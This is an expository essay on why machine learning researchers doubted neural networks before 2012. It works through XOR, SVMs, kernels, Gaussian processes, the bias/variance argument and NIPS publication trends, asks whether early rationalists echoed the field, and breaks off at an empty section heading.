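# Machine learning's own doubts about neural networks before 2012, and how far early rationalists shared them

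## Neural networks, support vector machines and graphical models: what the argument was about

A neural network is a computer model made of layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a numerical weight, and training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the data. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. In the 2000s, most machine learning researchers preferred other methods. In 2007 and 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose blog posts became founding texts of the rationalist community, belittled neural networks as an old idea with good marketing. Was he repeating the experts of the day or making his own mistake?

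If he took his view from the field, what looks like an error today is mainly the field's, and he can be blamed at most for trusting it. He is partly responsible if public results in 2008 already gave reason to doubt that view, or if he went further than the researchers did. A fair answer has to rest on the evidence available in 2008, when nobody had seen what very large networks would later do.

### The people on each side

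Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio are the best-known researchers who stayed with neural networks. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in 1987, a year after he co-wrote the paper that popularized the standard training method. LeCun spent a postdoctoral year with him, then went to Bell Labs and built networks that read handwriting well enough that banks were using them to process cheques by the mid-1990s. Bengio worked at the Université de Montréal. The term "deep learning", which refers to training networks with many layers, became common only after 2006.

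The early rationalists were writers rather than laboratory researchers. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) set out a theory of how a general intelligence might work. Yudkowsky was by then a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute aimed to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves until they far surpass human intelligence. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues explain this aim in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. From 2006 Yudkowsky also wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias with the economist Robin Hanson, and in late 2008 the two argued there at length about the future of AI. The community site LessWrong grew out of the blog in 2009.

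### Learning from labelled examples

Much of the rivalry between methods concerned supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Grosse's lecture notes *Linear Classification* use a spam filter as an example. Someone has sorted a large collection of emails by hand, and the program must find a rule that reproduces the sorting and also works on new emails.

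The simplest kind of rule is linear. Each example is described by numbers x1, x2 and so on. The rule multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and gives the answer yes if the total is above zero. With two inputs, the border between yes and no is a straight line. If the inputs are 0 or 1, a rule like this can compute AND. With both weights at 1 and b at −1.5, the total is positive only when both inputs are 1.

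A linear rule cannot compute XOR, or "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The rule would have to output yes at (0,1) and (1,0), and no at (0,0) and (1,1). Grosse proves this is impossible by noting that if a linear rule gives the same output at two points, it gives that output everywhere on the segment between them. The segment between the two yes points and the segment between the two no points both pass through (0.5, 0.5), so the rule would have to output both yes and no there.

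Grosse applies the same argument to images of 16 pixels, with two patterns that each light up four of them. If each pattern can appear at any position, wrapping round at the edge, no linear rule on the raw pixels can tell the two patterns apart.

The program needs another feature besides x1 and x2. A neural network learns such features from the data, while a kernel method starts with a large set of features that its designer fixed in advance. Much of the technical disagreement stems from the choice between these two approaches.

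### How a neural network learns XOR

A unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum, as the linear rule does, and then applies a nonlinear function f, so its output is f(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + b). The function must be nonlinear because layers of purely linear units are equivalent to a single linear layer, as Grosse shows in *Multilayer Perceptrons*, so stacking them gains nothing. The layers between input and output are called "hidden" because the training data do not specify what they should compute.

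Two hidden units are enough for XOR. In Grosse's design one unit detects that at least one input is 1, the other detects that both are, and the output turns on for the first without the second. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), gives a version in which f leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

| x1 | x2 | h1 = max(0, x1 + x2) | h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) | Output: h1 − 2·h2 |
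|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Here a person picked the weights. Training has to find them, and it does so by gradient descent. Start with small random weights and measure the error E, which for one example is half the squared difference between the output y and the target t. Then change every weight by the rule

w := w − η ∂E/∂w

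The derivative ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as that weight grows. The minus sign makes the step go in the direction that reduces the error, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The method doesn't work with units that jump abruptly from 0 to 1, because their slope is zero almost everywhere. Networks of the period typically used a smooth S-shaped function such as 1/(1 + e^−z) instead.

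Backpropagation is an efficient way to compute all of those derivatives. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, describe it as two passes. The forward pass computes the outputs of each layer in turn, from the input upwards. The backward pass starts from the error and applies the chain rule of calculus in the other direction. For a network with one output, let z be the weighted sum that reaches the output unit, and let δ = (y − t)·f′(z). A hidden unit with output h and outgoing weight v then has:

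- derivative for the outgoing weight v: δ·h
- error signal of the hidden unit: δ_h = δ·v·f′(z_h), where z_h is its own weighted sum
- derivative for the weight that leads into it from input x: δ_h·x

With more layers, the same step repeats, and each layer reuses the error signals from the layer above. Where a unit feeds several others, their signals are added up. One backward pass gives the derivative for every weight, whereas estimating them by changing one weight at a time would take a separate run for each.

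### How a support vector machine does it

A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear rule plus a principle for choosing among lines. Where many lines separate the two classes, it picks the one with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest example. A line that passes close to the training examples will easily misjudge new ones that differ a little. With the labels t written as +1 and −1, training means solving this problem:

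minimize ½‖w‖² + C·Σξᵢ, subject to tᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Grosse derives an equivalent form in *Support Vector Machines and Boosting*. The margin equals 1/‖w‖, so shrinking the weights widens it. The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which example i falls short of the margin, and the constant C sets the penalty for falling short. When C is high, nearly every example has to meet the margin, and lowering C allows a few to fall short so that the margin can be wider.

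On its own this is a straight line, so it still fails on XOR. XOR becomes solvable with a third feature, the product x1·x2, which is 1 only at (1,1). The rule "answer yes if x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 − 0.5 is above zero" then gets all four points right. It is linear in the three features, though its border in the original two inputs is curved.

Someone still has to think of the product, and kernels largely remove that burden. An SVM uses its examples only through dot products between pairs of them, so one can swap the dot product for another measure of similarity, the kernel. *Learning from Examples*, a chapter in the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, uses the kernel K(a, b) = (a·b)². Multiplied out for two inputs, it is

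(a1·b1 + a2·b2)² = a1²·b1² + a2²·b2² + 2·a1·a2·b1·b2

which is the ordinary dot product of two longer lists, (a1², a2², √2·a1·a2) and (b1², b2², √2·b1·b2). The product feature is in there, although the program never computes it separately. Since squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, the features for XOR are simply x1, x2 and √2 times their product. With this kernel and any C above 6, the SVM's solution works out as 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 4·x1·x2 − 1. That is the rule from the last paragraph, doubled, and it scores the four points at exactly −1, +1, +1 and −1. Other kernels stand for billions of features, or infinitely many, at little extra cost.

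A neural network can arrive at the same rule. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) draw an XOR network with a single hidden unit that turns on only when both inputs are 1, so for these inputs it computes the product x1·x2. The output unit receives x1 and x2 directly, each with weight +1, and the hidden unit's output with weight −2, and its threshold is 0.5. These are the same numbers as before. Both methods can therefore express this rule, but the network has to learn the product through training.

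### One optimum or many

Learning features makes training harder. Once the features are fixed, training an SVM is a convex problem, so every local optimum is global. The error surface is shaped like a bowl, and the solver reaches the bottom from any starting point. The 1985 report also describes the error surface of networks without hidden units as a bowl with one minimum. With hidden units, the surface is no longer a bowl, because the output weights multiply values that depend on other weights.

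The XOR network in the table shows that a neural network's error surface need not be a bowl. Swapping the network's two hidden units, along with their weights, changes the list of weights but not the outputs, so there are at least two perfect solutions. On a bowl, the point halfway between them would also be perfect. Here the halfway point is a network with two identical hidden units, which outputs 0, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 on the four inputs. Its mean squared error is about 1.7, while answering 0.5 every time would give 0.25. There is a hill between the two solutions, and which side gradient descent ends on depends on the random starting weights.

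Still, training need not get stuck. XOR was thought to trap networks in local minima until Hamey, in *XOR has no local minima*, proved that it has none. But for larger networks, Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, found that the number of minima grows rapidly as one adds hidden units and falls under a stronger penalty on large weights. Even when a surface has many minima, nearly all of them can be good. The 1986 paper called local minima the method's most obvious drawback but reported that its networks very rarely got stuck in bad ones. This happened only in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and adding a few more created paths around the barriers.

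So in 1986 supporters of neural networks were already relying on experience, whereas supporters of SVMs could later cite a theorem. MIT's course notes *Neural Networks* credit SVMs and kernel methods with "guaranteed convergence and no local optima". But the theorem guarantees only the best fit that the chosen features allow, and those features may be poor. With the hindsight of 2016, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville argue in *Deep Feedforward Networks* that very generic kernels can always fit the training set but often do badly on new data, and that learning the features was worth the loss of convexity. It is harder to say how much of that anyone could have known in 2008.

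### Graphical models

Graphical models, the other main alternative, start from probability. The model is a joint probability distribution over all the variables of interest, and a graph shows which variables depend directly on which. In a Bayesian network, the kind with arrows, the joint probability is a product with one factor per variable:

P(x1, …, xn) = P(x1 | parents of x1) × … × P(xn | parents of xn)

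where the parents of a variable are those with an arrow into it. Suppose a disease causes fever and cough, and the two symptoms are otherwise unrelated. Then P(disease, fever, cough) = P(disease) × P(fever | disease) × P(cough | disease). The saving grows quickly. For a disease with ten symptoms, a full table of probabilities needs 2,047 separate numbers, and the factored model needs 21.

The model can also be used to infer causes from symptoms. Say that 1 patient in 100 has the disease, that 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy have a fever, and that 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy have a cough. A fever alone raises the probability of disease from 1% to about 8%. Fever and cough together raise it to about 42%. Anyone who doubts the answer can check each number that went into it against patient records.

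A graphical model of this kind can represent XOR easily, with two arrows into y and a four-row table that the program fills in by counting. But the table doubles with every further input and passes a million rows at twenty, so the approach depends on finding a graph with few arrows. If some of the variables never appear in the data, counting is not enough, and local optima are a problem here too.

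### Two different doubts

People who recall that the early rationalists "dismissed neural networks" tend to conflate two claims. One is a capability doubt, that neural networks will not lead to general intelligence. The other is a safety objection, that a neural network, even if it works, is too opaque to trust with great power. A person can hold either without the other, since someone might think networks are a dead end and therefore harmless, or expect them to succeed and fear the consequences.

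The worked examples partly show where the safety objection comes from. The XOR network in the table is easy to read because a person chose its weights. *Deep Feedforward Networks* points out that gradient descent would usually not find such clean whole numbers. A trained network may also have millions of weights, none with a label such as "share of the sick who have a fever". Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky later drew this contrast between neural networks and Bayesian networks, in a passage quoted in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*.

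The successes of neural networks since 2012 are strong evidence against the doubt about their capability. They do not refute the safety objection, which was always about networks that work. A scornful sentence about neural networks from 2008 does not always show whether its writer doubted their capability or their safety.

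## Why machine learning turned away from neural networks, 1992 to 2000

In the late 1980s many engineers hoped that a neural network could learn to recognize objects or speech from raw examples, without hand-written rules. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, gave a statistical argument that this would not work for hard problems. The argument is about how many examples learning takes, so it would apply even if training always found the best possible weights.

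### Bias and variance

Imagine training the same network many times, each time on a fresh set of examples from the same source. For a given input, its output f will differ from one training set to the next. Let f̄ be the average of these outputs and g the correct answer. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

average of (f − g)² = (f̄ − g)² + average of (f − f̄)²

This follows from writing f − g as (f − f̄) + (f̄ − g) and squaring it. The cross term averages to zero because f − f̄ does. The term (f̄ − g)² is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging. The average of (f − f̄)² is the variance, which measures how much the output depends on the particular training set.

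If the correct answer is 10 and a flexible method, trained separately on three data sets, gives 7, 10 and 13, its bias is zero and its variance is 6. A rigid method that gives 8 every time has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. Its average squared error is therefore 4, compared with 6 for the flexible method, even though it never gives the correct answer.

A network with few hidden units is rigid, which gives it high bias. Adding hidden units reduces the bias but raises the variance, because the network can then fit accidents in the data. More examples reduce the variance. Problems such as vision pose a dilemma because they seem to need a very flexible learner, which needs more examples than anyone can collect.

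Geman and colleagues tested this on 1,200 handwritten digits from Bell Laboratories, each 16 pixels by 16. To make the task harder, they flipped each pixel with a probability of 20%. They trained networks on 200 digits at a time, usually with 50 different training sets, and measured bias and variance on 600 digits not used in training. With four hidden units, the error on new digits was lowest after about 100 steps of gradient descent. Further training improved the fit to the training digits but raised the error on new ones. Adding hidden units lowered the bias and, on the whole, raised the variance. Even the best networks misread roughly 40% of the corrupted digits.

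Unexpectedly, the variance dipped for the largest networks, which had up to 24 hidden units. A network with 24 hidden units has about 6,400 weights, and it was trained on only 200 digits. Geman and colleagues suspected that stopping the training early had affected the result. That was a fair reading, since they had run the largest network only ten times.

In "Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma" (1992), Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat concluded that the feedforward networks of the day were "largely inadequate" for difficult problems in perception. They argued that faster computers would not help because there were too few training examples. For a task like reading every legible handwritten character, they wrote, a sufficiently large training set "exists only in theory". They also saw no reason to expect hidden units with adjustable weights to do much better than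 other nonlinear devices, such as Gaussian kernels.

Geman and colleagues proposed building the right bias into the machine. In another experiment, on clean digits, they used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the most common label among the stored images most similar to it. It did almost exactly as well as the neural network when they measured similarity by the number of matching pixels. The error fell markedly when they instead measured how little one image had to be bent to match the other. So a better representation helped more than a different learning method did. They also cited LeCun's zip code reader, whose connections LeCun had restricted to suit images, as a case where a constrained network beat a general-purpose one. They were criticizing networks that start with no knowledge of their task, and they allowed that specialized ones could work.

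### Breiman's questions

The statistician Leo Breiman came at the same problem from the opposite side. After refereeing papers for NIPS, the field's leading conference, he published his reflections in 1995. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, reprint his list of questions about neural networks that he considered largely unanswered. In paraphrase, they are:

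- Why do networks with a great many weights not overfit, that is, fit the accidents of their training data?
- How many parameters does a network effectively have?
- Why does backpropagation not end up in a poor local minimum?
- When should one stop training?

When Breiman asked about overfitting and local minima, he assumed that neural networks work. Geman and colleagues had seen networks overfit when trained on 200 digits, but Breiman asked why networks with many parameters so often didn't overfit.

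Breiman was not opposed to neural networks. In the same reflections he wrote that mathematical theory was not critical to the development of machine learning. Later, Breiman (2001) urged statisticians to make more use of predictive methods such as decision trees and neural networks, and guessed that only 2% of them worked that way. His list shows that a careful outsider in 1995 could see that networks gave good results which nobody could explain. Researchers could trust the results and wait for an explanation, or look for a method that already had one.

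### What support vector machines offered

Vladimir Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, which drew on his theory from the 1970s, compared two ways to pick a rule. The obvious way is to minimize the error on the training set. Vapnik's alternative was to sort the possible rules into nested families, from rigid to flexible, and balance training error against flexibility. He illustrated the gains on zip codes.

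His measure of flexibility, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is three. No line can separate the two classes in the XOR problem, which has four points, and every other set of four points also has a labelling that no line can produce. The VC dimension of linear rules rises by one with each added feature, so by this measure an SVM whose kernel represents billions of features should overfit badly.

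The margin is what saves it. Suppose that an SVM with b = 0 separates N training examples with margin γ, and that no example lies further than R from the origin in the kernel's feature space. Then

expected error rate on new examples ≤ (1/N) × average of (R/γ)²

where the left side refers to an SVM trained on N − 1 examples, and both averages run over random draws of the data. The number of features does not appear.

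The proof uses leave-one-out testing, in which each of the N examples is left out in turn and an SVM trained on the others is tested on it. The share of failures is a fair estimate of the error rate. An SVM trained on all N examples gives each one a number αᵢ ≥ 0, which measures how strongly that example constrains the boundary. These numbers add up to 1/γ², and a left-out example can fail only if its αᵢ is at least 1/R², so at most (R/γ)² examples can fail.

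If R = 1 and γ = 0.1, then (R/γ)² is 100, and the expected error is at most 1% with 10,000 examples. With only 100 examples the limit is 100%, which is uninformative because no error rate can be higher.

The theorem does not guarantee a wide margin, because that depends on whether the kernel suits the problem, which can be discovered only by training. The theorem also assumes that new examples come from the same source as the old ones, and this version requires classes that the SVM can separate without error. Most importantly, it gives only an upper limit on the error, so a method with a useless limit, or none, may still have a small error. Geman and colleagues had made this point about the limits then known for neural networks. Those limits implied that networks needed discouraging numbers of examples, but the analysis covered the worst case and was not tight.

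SVMs were also easier to use. The user chose a kernel and the constant C, and the solver returned the same answer every time. A network's user had to choose the number of layers and units, the learning rate, the starting weights and when to stop training. In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a lecture given after networks had regained popularity, Hinton grants that SVMs took less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a much better theory. Those were good reasons to switch for someone with a few thousand examples and little time.

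### Networks of infinite width

A different challenge came from researchers who liked neural networks and wanted to train them on sounder principles. The Bayesian approach starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights, called the prior, and updates it using the data. It then makes predictions by averaging over all possible weights, weighted by their probability, rather than choosing a single best set.

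Radford Neal asked what such a prior implies when the network is very wide. Take one hidden layer of K units, each with its own input weights u, its output weight v and a nonlinear function h:

f(x) = (1/√K) × (v₁·h(u₁·x) + … + v_K·h(u_K·x))

Draw all the weights at random, with the output weights averaging zero and having variance 1. For a fixed input x, the K terms are independent random numbers of the same kind. By the central limit theorem, their scaled sum approaches a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution as K grows. For two inputs x and x′, the outputs are correlated because they pass through the same hidden units, and their covariance is

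C(x, x′) = average of h(u·x)·h(u·x′)

The same reasoning applies to any number of inputs at once. A random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian is called a Gaussian process, and C specifies this one completely.

So an infinitely wide network needs no weights. Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, worked out C for two types of hidden unit. For an S-shaped unit whose random input weights have variance s, it is

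C(x, x′) = (2/π) × arcsin( s·(x·x′) / √((1 + s‖x‖²)(1 + s‖x′‖²)) )

This is a kernel. The predicted output for a new x is a₁·C(x, x₁) + … + a_N·C(x, x_N), where x₁ to x_N are the training inputs and the numbers a come from solving N linear equations. This involves no gradient descent and no local minima. Williams noted the paradox that an infinite network may be easier to compute with than a finite one. *Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Classification via Hybrid Monte Carlo* adds that Gaussian processes have only a few parameters to set and had done about as well as the best available methods on earlier tests.

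In his tutorial *Gaussian processes* (1997), MacKay was surprised by how much a single Gaussian distribution could do. A Gaussian process is a smoothing device that blends the known answers for similar inputs. MacKay asked whether the field had over-hyped neural networks or underrated smoothing. If smoothing could match a network, the network's hidden units were perhaps learning nothing of value.

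But in this limit the function C is fixed before any data arrive, so the features never adapt to the task. In *Computing with Finite and Infinite Networks* (NIPS 2000), Winther calculated how many more examples a learner needs as a result. He generated data with a "teacher" network of d inputs and K hidden units, and compared a Gaussian process with a finite Bayesian network of the same form as the teacher. The number of examples the Gaussian process needs to learn features that multiply s inputs together, such as x1·x2 for s = 2, grows like dˢ, while the number the finite network needs to learn all the features grows like d × K.

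Winther's simulations used d = 30 and K = 5, for which his theory puts the turning point at about 375 examples. With fewer examples, both learners learn only the linear part of the rule and do equally well. With more, each hidden unit of the finite network comes to match one of the teacher's, and the network's error drops. The Gaussian process would need on the order of 30³, or 27,000, examples for its next improvement. The comparison favours the network because a network produced the data. Winther's training algorithm also sometimes got stuck before it found the better solution. Still, by the end of the decade, this published result gave a concrete reason to expect adjustable hidden units to beat fixed kernels on some problems.

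Winther's formula may also explain why few people noticed a difference. SVMs recognised handwritten digits well with kernels that multiply four pixels together, after training on 10,000 to 100,000 images. If the 400 pixels had varied independently, SVMs would have needed about 400⁴, or 26 billion, images. Winther inferred that digit images effectively vary in only about ten dimensions. If so, smoothing was nearly enough for the field's favourite test.

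### Two bets at Bell Labs

Much of this argument took place inside one institution. Law, in *Bell Labs and the 'neural' network, 1986–1996*, describes how the Adaptive Systems Research Department there assembled thousands of digit images from the US Postal Service to train and test neural networks. Larry Jackel headed the department. He had also handled the article by Geman and colleagues for the journal that published it. In 1995 he and Vapnik made two bets on paper, and Hinton shows the document in his lecture and gives its terms:

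| Who made the prediction | By when | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackel | 2000 | People will understand in theory, with conditions and bounds, why big networks trained with backpropagation work well on large data sets | Wrong |
| Vapnik | 2005 | Nobody will be using big networks of that kind | Wrong |

Vapnik took the other side of Jackel's prediction and added a condition: if he worked out the theory himself, he would win anyway.

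Jackel's prediction had still not come true by 2023, when Mingard and colleagues wrote that there was no consensus on why networks with more weights than data points work so well. *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks* (2024) treats Breiman's questions about overfitting and local minima as still open.

Jackel's prediction assumed that big networks worked well on large data sets, and he and Vapnik disagreed about whether anyone would soon explain why. Vapnik also predicted that people would stop using such networks, which could happen even if they worked. Researchers did not always treat neural networks and SVMs as rivals. *Neural Networks and Other Numerical Learning Techniques for Pattern Recognition*, which Vapnik co-wrote with LeCun, Bengio and others, treats both as gradient-based methods for large problems. In a later handout, Vapnik listed neural nets alongside SVMs among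 the methods that can generalize from data with very many dimensions.

### Which arguments held up

The variance argument was mathematically sound and good advice for the data sets of the 1990s. Its weak point was the forecast that training sets for perception would always be too small. Hinton has since said that computers were then thousands of times too slow and labelled data sets hundreds of times too small. He is not a neutral witness, but Geman and colleagues had also identified a shortage of examples, which they thought was permanent. They were also right that networks for images benefit from built-in structure. By Hinton's account, convolutional networks, which reuse the same small set of weights across an image, were the exception to the general failure of many-layered networks in those years.

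The number of weights in a network turned out to be a poor guide to overfitting. Mingard and colleagues describe the pattern now known as double descent, in which the error on new data peaks when a model has about as many parameters as data points, then falls again as the model grows beyond that. Nobody could have inferred this from the dip that Geman and colleagues saw in ten runs. But anyone in the 1990s who used Neal's result was already using a network with infinitely many weights, and it did not overfit hopelessly. Winther reports that Neal saw no reason for a Bayesian to limit a network's size except to save computation.

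Inferring from weak bounds that networks were weak was a mistake even by the standards of the time, since an upper limit on error can't show that the error is large. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a post on LessWrong, points out that if the VC bounds were roughly tight, no network with even 100,000 parameters could do anything useful on new data. A 2016 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, recounted by Mingard and colleagues, shows that the bounds are far from tight. The same network could perfectly fit a standard set of small photographs with either correct or random labels. A bound that depends only on what a network can fit has to allow for the random labels, so it guarantees nothing. Yet networks trained on the correct labels do well on new photographs.

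Convexity made training faster and more repeatable, but this did not mean that training without it would end badly. Both the experience of 1986 and Breiman's question about local minima suggested otherwise. Networks with many layers did train badly in the 1990s, but local minima were probably not the cause. Hinton largely blames starting weights that were too small. In the backward pass, each layer multiplies the error signal by a weight and by the slope of the unit, which is at most 1/4 for the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−z). With weights of about 1, ten layers shrink the signal along any one path at least a millionfold, and smaller weights shrink it further.

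## How marginal neural networks were between 2000 and 2009

In 2000 the organizers of NIPS pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. Papers with titles that mentioned support vector machines, Bayesian networks or variational methods, which approximate probability calculations too large to do exactly, were more likely to be accepted. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt of Microsoft Research report this in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003). They add that neural networks had been extremely popular in the early 1990s but had fallen out of favour over the previous five years.

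This happened at a conference that grew out of research on neural networks. Its name, NIPS, stands for Neural Information Processing Systems. Fesenmaier's *How Caltech Launched a Leading AI Conference* traces it to a Caltech workshop where 75 people discussed the network model that John Hopfield published in 1982. A larger meeting in 1986 drew about 150 scientists, and the first official conference, in Denver in November 1987, drew about 600.

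Simard and colleagues give no figures, and such a correlation can have several causes, so the remark does not prove prejudice. Reviewers may have disliked the subject. The submissions may also have been weaker on average, especially if many strong researchers had already moved to other methods. Authors who knew the subject's reputation could also leave the words out of their titles, in which case counting titles would underestimate the amount of work on networks. Whatever the cause, an author who heard the remark had a reason to change topics or describe the work in other terms.

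### Neural networks in the NIPS proceedings

Three studies that appeared between 2017 and 2025 used computers to track the topics of published papers. These studies did not exist in 2008, though anyone could read the proceedings then.

*Clustering and Model Selection via Penalized Likelihood for Different-sized Categorical Data Vectors* (2017) sorts 5,804 NIPS papers from 1987 to 2015 into 31 clusters by how often they use each of 300 common words. *Topic Space Trajectories* (Schaefermeier, Stumme and Hanika, 2020) uses an algorithm to find 22 topics, each a weighted list of words, in the abstracts of about 61,000 papers from leading machine learning conferences and journals. One topic covers the architecture and training of neural networks, and another covers networks closer to biology, with words such as "spike" and "synaptic".

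*Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a different method on NIPS papers from 1987 to 2019. A language model wrote 20 questions about how each paper related neural networks to Bayesian modelling, and a language model also answered them. A statistical model then grouped the answers into five typical patterns, which the paper calls narratives.

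| Study | Neural networks | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| *Clustering and Model Selection via Penalized Likelihood for Different-sized Categorical Data Vectors* | Steady decline from 1987 to 2015 | SVMs peak in the late 1990s; Bayesian inference rises throughout |
| Schaefermeier and colleagues | NIPS drifts away from both network topics, then back towards architecture from about 2010 | Across all venues, optimization and Bayesian inference gain after 2000 |
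| Bai and colleagues | Out of favour from about 1999 to 2013 | The Bayesian narrative dominates from 2006 to 2015 |

All three studies find that neural networks had lost ground at NIPS by 2000 and had not regained it by 2009, but they differ on the recovery. The 2017 study misses the boom after 2012. It attributes this to a change in vocabulary from about 2011, as the field turned to deep learning, so a cluster built from the old words doesn't include the new work.

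The other two also have weaknesses. Bai and colleagues chose their question because they already knew the story of the networks' decline and return, so their study was not a blind test. Their language model also described the dominant Bayesian narrative as one about modern Bayesian neural networks, so some of the work in that narrative may have used networks too. Schaefermeier and colleagues measured topics' shares, and the shares across all venues depend on which venues are in the data. A new machine learning journal and a large batch of papers from the World Wide Web conference entered the data in 2001 and shrank the share of everything else. Total output was also growing, so a topic could lose half its share while researchers wrote as many papers on it as before.

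According to the 2017 count, SVMs' share of NIPS papers peaked surprisingly early and was already falling in the years when people remember them as the method that beat neural networks. Bayesian methods were in fashion at NIPS in the mid-2000s. SVMs were becoming a standard tool, which people use a great deal but write fewer theoretical papers about.

### The data miners' ten algorithms

Data mining, the search for useful patterns in large databases, had its own conferences and preferred algorithms. In September 2006 the organizers of the IEEE International Conference on Data Mining (ICDM) asked the winners of two major awards in the field to nominate up to ten algorithms each. *Top 10 algorithms in data mining* (Wu, Kumar and colleagues, 2007) reports that all but one replied. Each nomination came with a short justification and a representative publication. The organizers dropped any with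 fewer than 50 citations on Google Scholar, which left 18 candidates.

The award winners and the programme committees of three conferences then voted. On 21 December 2006 the 145 people at a panel in Hong Kong held an open vote, which produced the same ten algorithms:

- for classification: SVMs, the decision-tree methods C4.5 and CART, nearest neighbours, naive Bayes, and AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one
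- for grouping and modelling data: k-means and EM, a method for fitting models with hidden variables
- for links and associations: PageRank, which ranks web pages, and Apriori, which finds items that often occur together

Wu and colleagues called SVMs "a must try" and described them as among the most robust and accurate of the well-known methods. Neural networks were not among the ten, or even on the list of candidates that ICDM posted. The citation filter can hardly explain their absence, because naive Bayes passed it with an article that had 51 citations, and the 1986 paper on backpropagation had far more. Most likely, none of the award winners nominated a neural network.

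The omission is striking, but the vote was not a poll of machine learning as a whole. Bayesian networks were also missing from the ballot, except for naive Bayes, their simplest case, even though Bayesian work dominated NIPS at the time. The organizers had also asked each nominator to cover different areas of data mining. As a result, seven of the 18 candidates dealt with tasks such as finding frequent sequences or ranking linked pages, where a neural network was not an obvious tool. Data miners in 2006 did not count neural networks among their main tools, but nobody had asked them what networks might do in ten years.

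### What the researchers remember

Yoshua Bengio said in a 2014 podcast that in the late 1990s and early 2000s he had to twist his students' arms to get them to work on neural networks. They were afraid that reviewers would reject their papers, and Bengio said this happened quite a bit, for reasons like "We don't do neural nets anymore". The podcast was recorded at NIPS with Hinton and LeCun, and is excerpted in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*.

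Researchers outside that trio tell similar stories. *La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) drew on anonymous interviews with three French computer scientists who had taken part in the revival. A computer vision researcher among them recalled that it was impossible to publish on neural networks until about 2010, and that when LeCun came to his laboratory as a visiting professor, somebody had to volunteer to have lunch with him. LeCun would say that his ten-layer network did as well as the kernel methods, and his hosts would ask what was new about it. He would reply that there was not enough data. Another interviewee remembered that supporters of SVMs objected for years that training a network was not a convex problem, and treated this objection as decisive.

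In 2007, by the same account, NIPS rejected papers from the group around Hinton, LeCun and Bengio. The group held its own session alongside the conference and bused the audience to a Vancouver hotel. The need for buses suggests more curiosity than the lunch story does. Rejections continued after the decade ended. In KDnuggets' *Talking Machine*, a summary of the podcast, LeCun recalls that a computer vision conference rejected a paper of his in 2011. He said the reviewers did not know convolutional networks and distrusted a system whose inner workings they could not understand.

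Funding was also scarce. Cardon and colleagues write that institutional support became very rare between 1995 and 2007, and that the group's main backer was the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), whose programme for this work began in 2004. Bengio also credits CIFAR with promoting the new wave of deep learning. Still, the research did not die out. Bengio had a laboratory and students throughout, though he had to pressure them to work on neural networks.

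These accounts all come from people whose approach succeeded. Hinton says in the podcast that the three of them knew networks would eventually be the answer. Other researchers must have been just as sure of unfashionable methods that didn't succeed, but nobody asks for their recollections. Later retellings also exaggerate how marginal the field was. A *Financial Times* profile of LeCun from January 2026, quoted in Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* (2026), describes neural networks in his student days in the 1980s as "practically a dead field". A commenter there objected that the field was alive enough for Bell Labs to hire LeCun to work on it. A 1987 meeting in Denver also drew 600 scientists.

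The memories of the 2000s are more credible than that. Simard and colleagues described the loss of favour in 2003, before anyone knew that neural networks would succeed, and the counts of NIPS papers are consistent with their account. The witnesses also admit unflattering facts. Hinton grants that other methods matched or beat neural networks on many problems in the 1990s. LeCun says that computer vision data sets then had only a few thousand training images. On data sets that small, older convolutional networks overfitted and did much worse than the standard vision systems. The French vision researcher recalled that perhaps five laboratories in the world could get such networks to work, and that his own could not.

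These admissions make some of the rejections look reasonable. A reviewer in 2004 who saw a network perform worse than a simpler method on 3,000 images had good grounds for preferring the simpler method. Bengio, however, was complaining about reviewers who rejected papers because of their subject. Both kinds of rejection probably happened, but nobody has published the reviews that would show how often.

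### Where neural networks stayed in use

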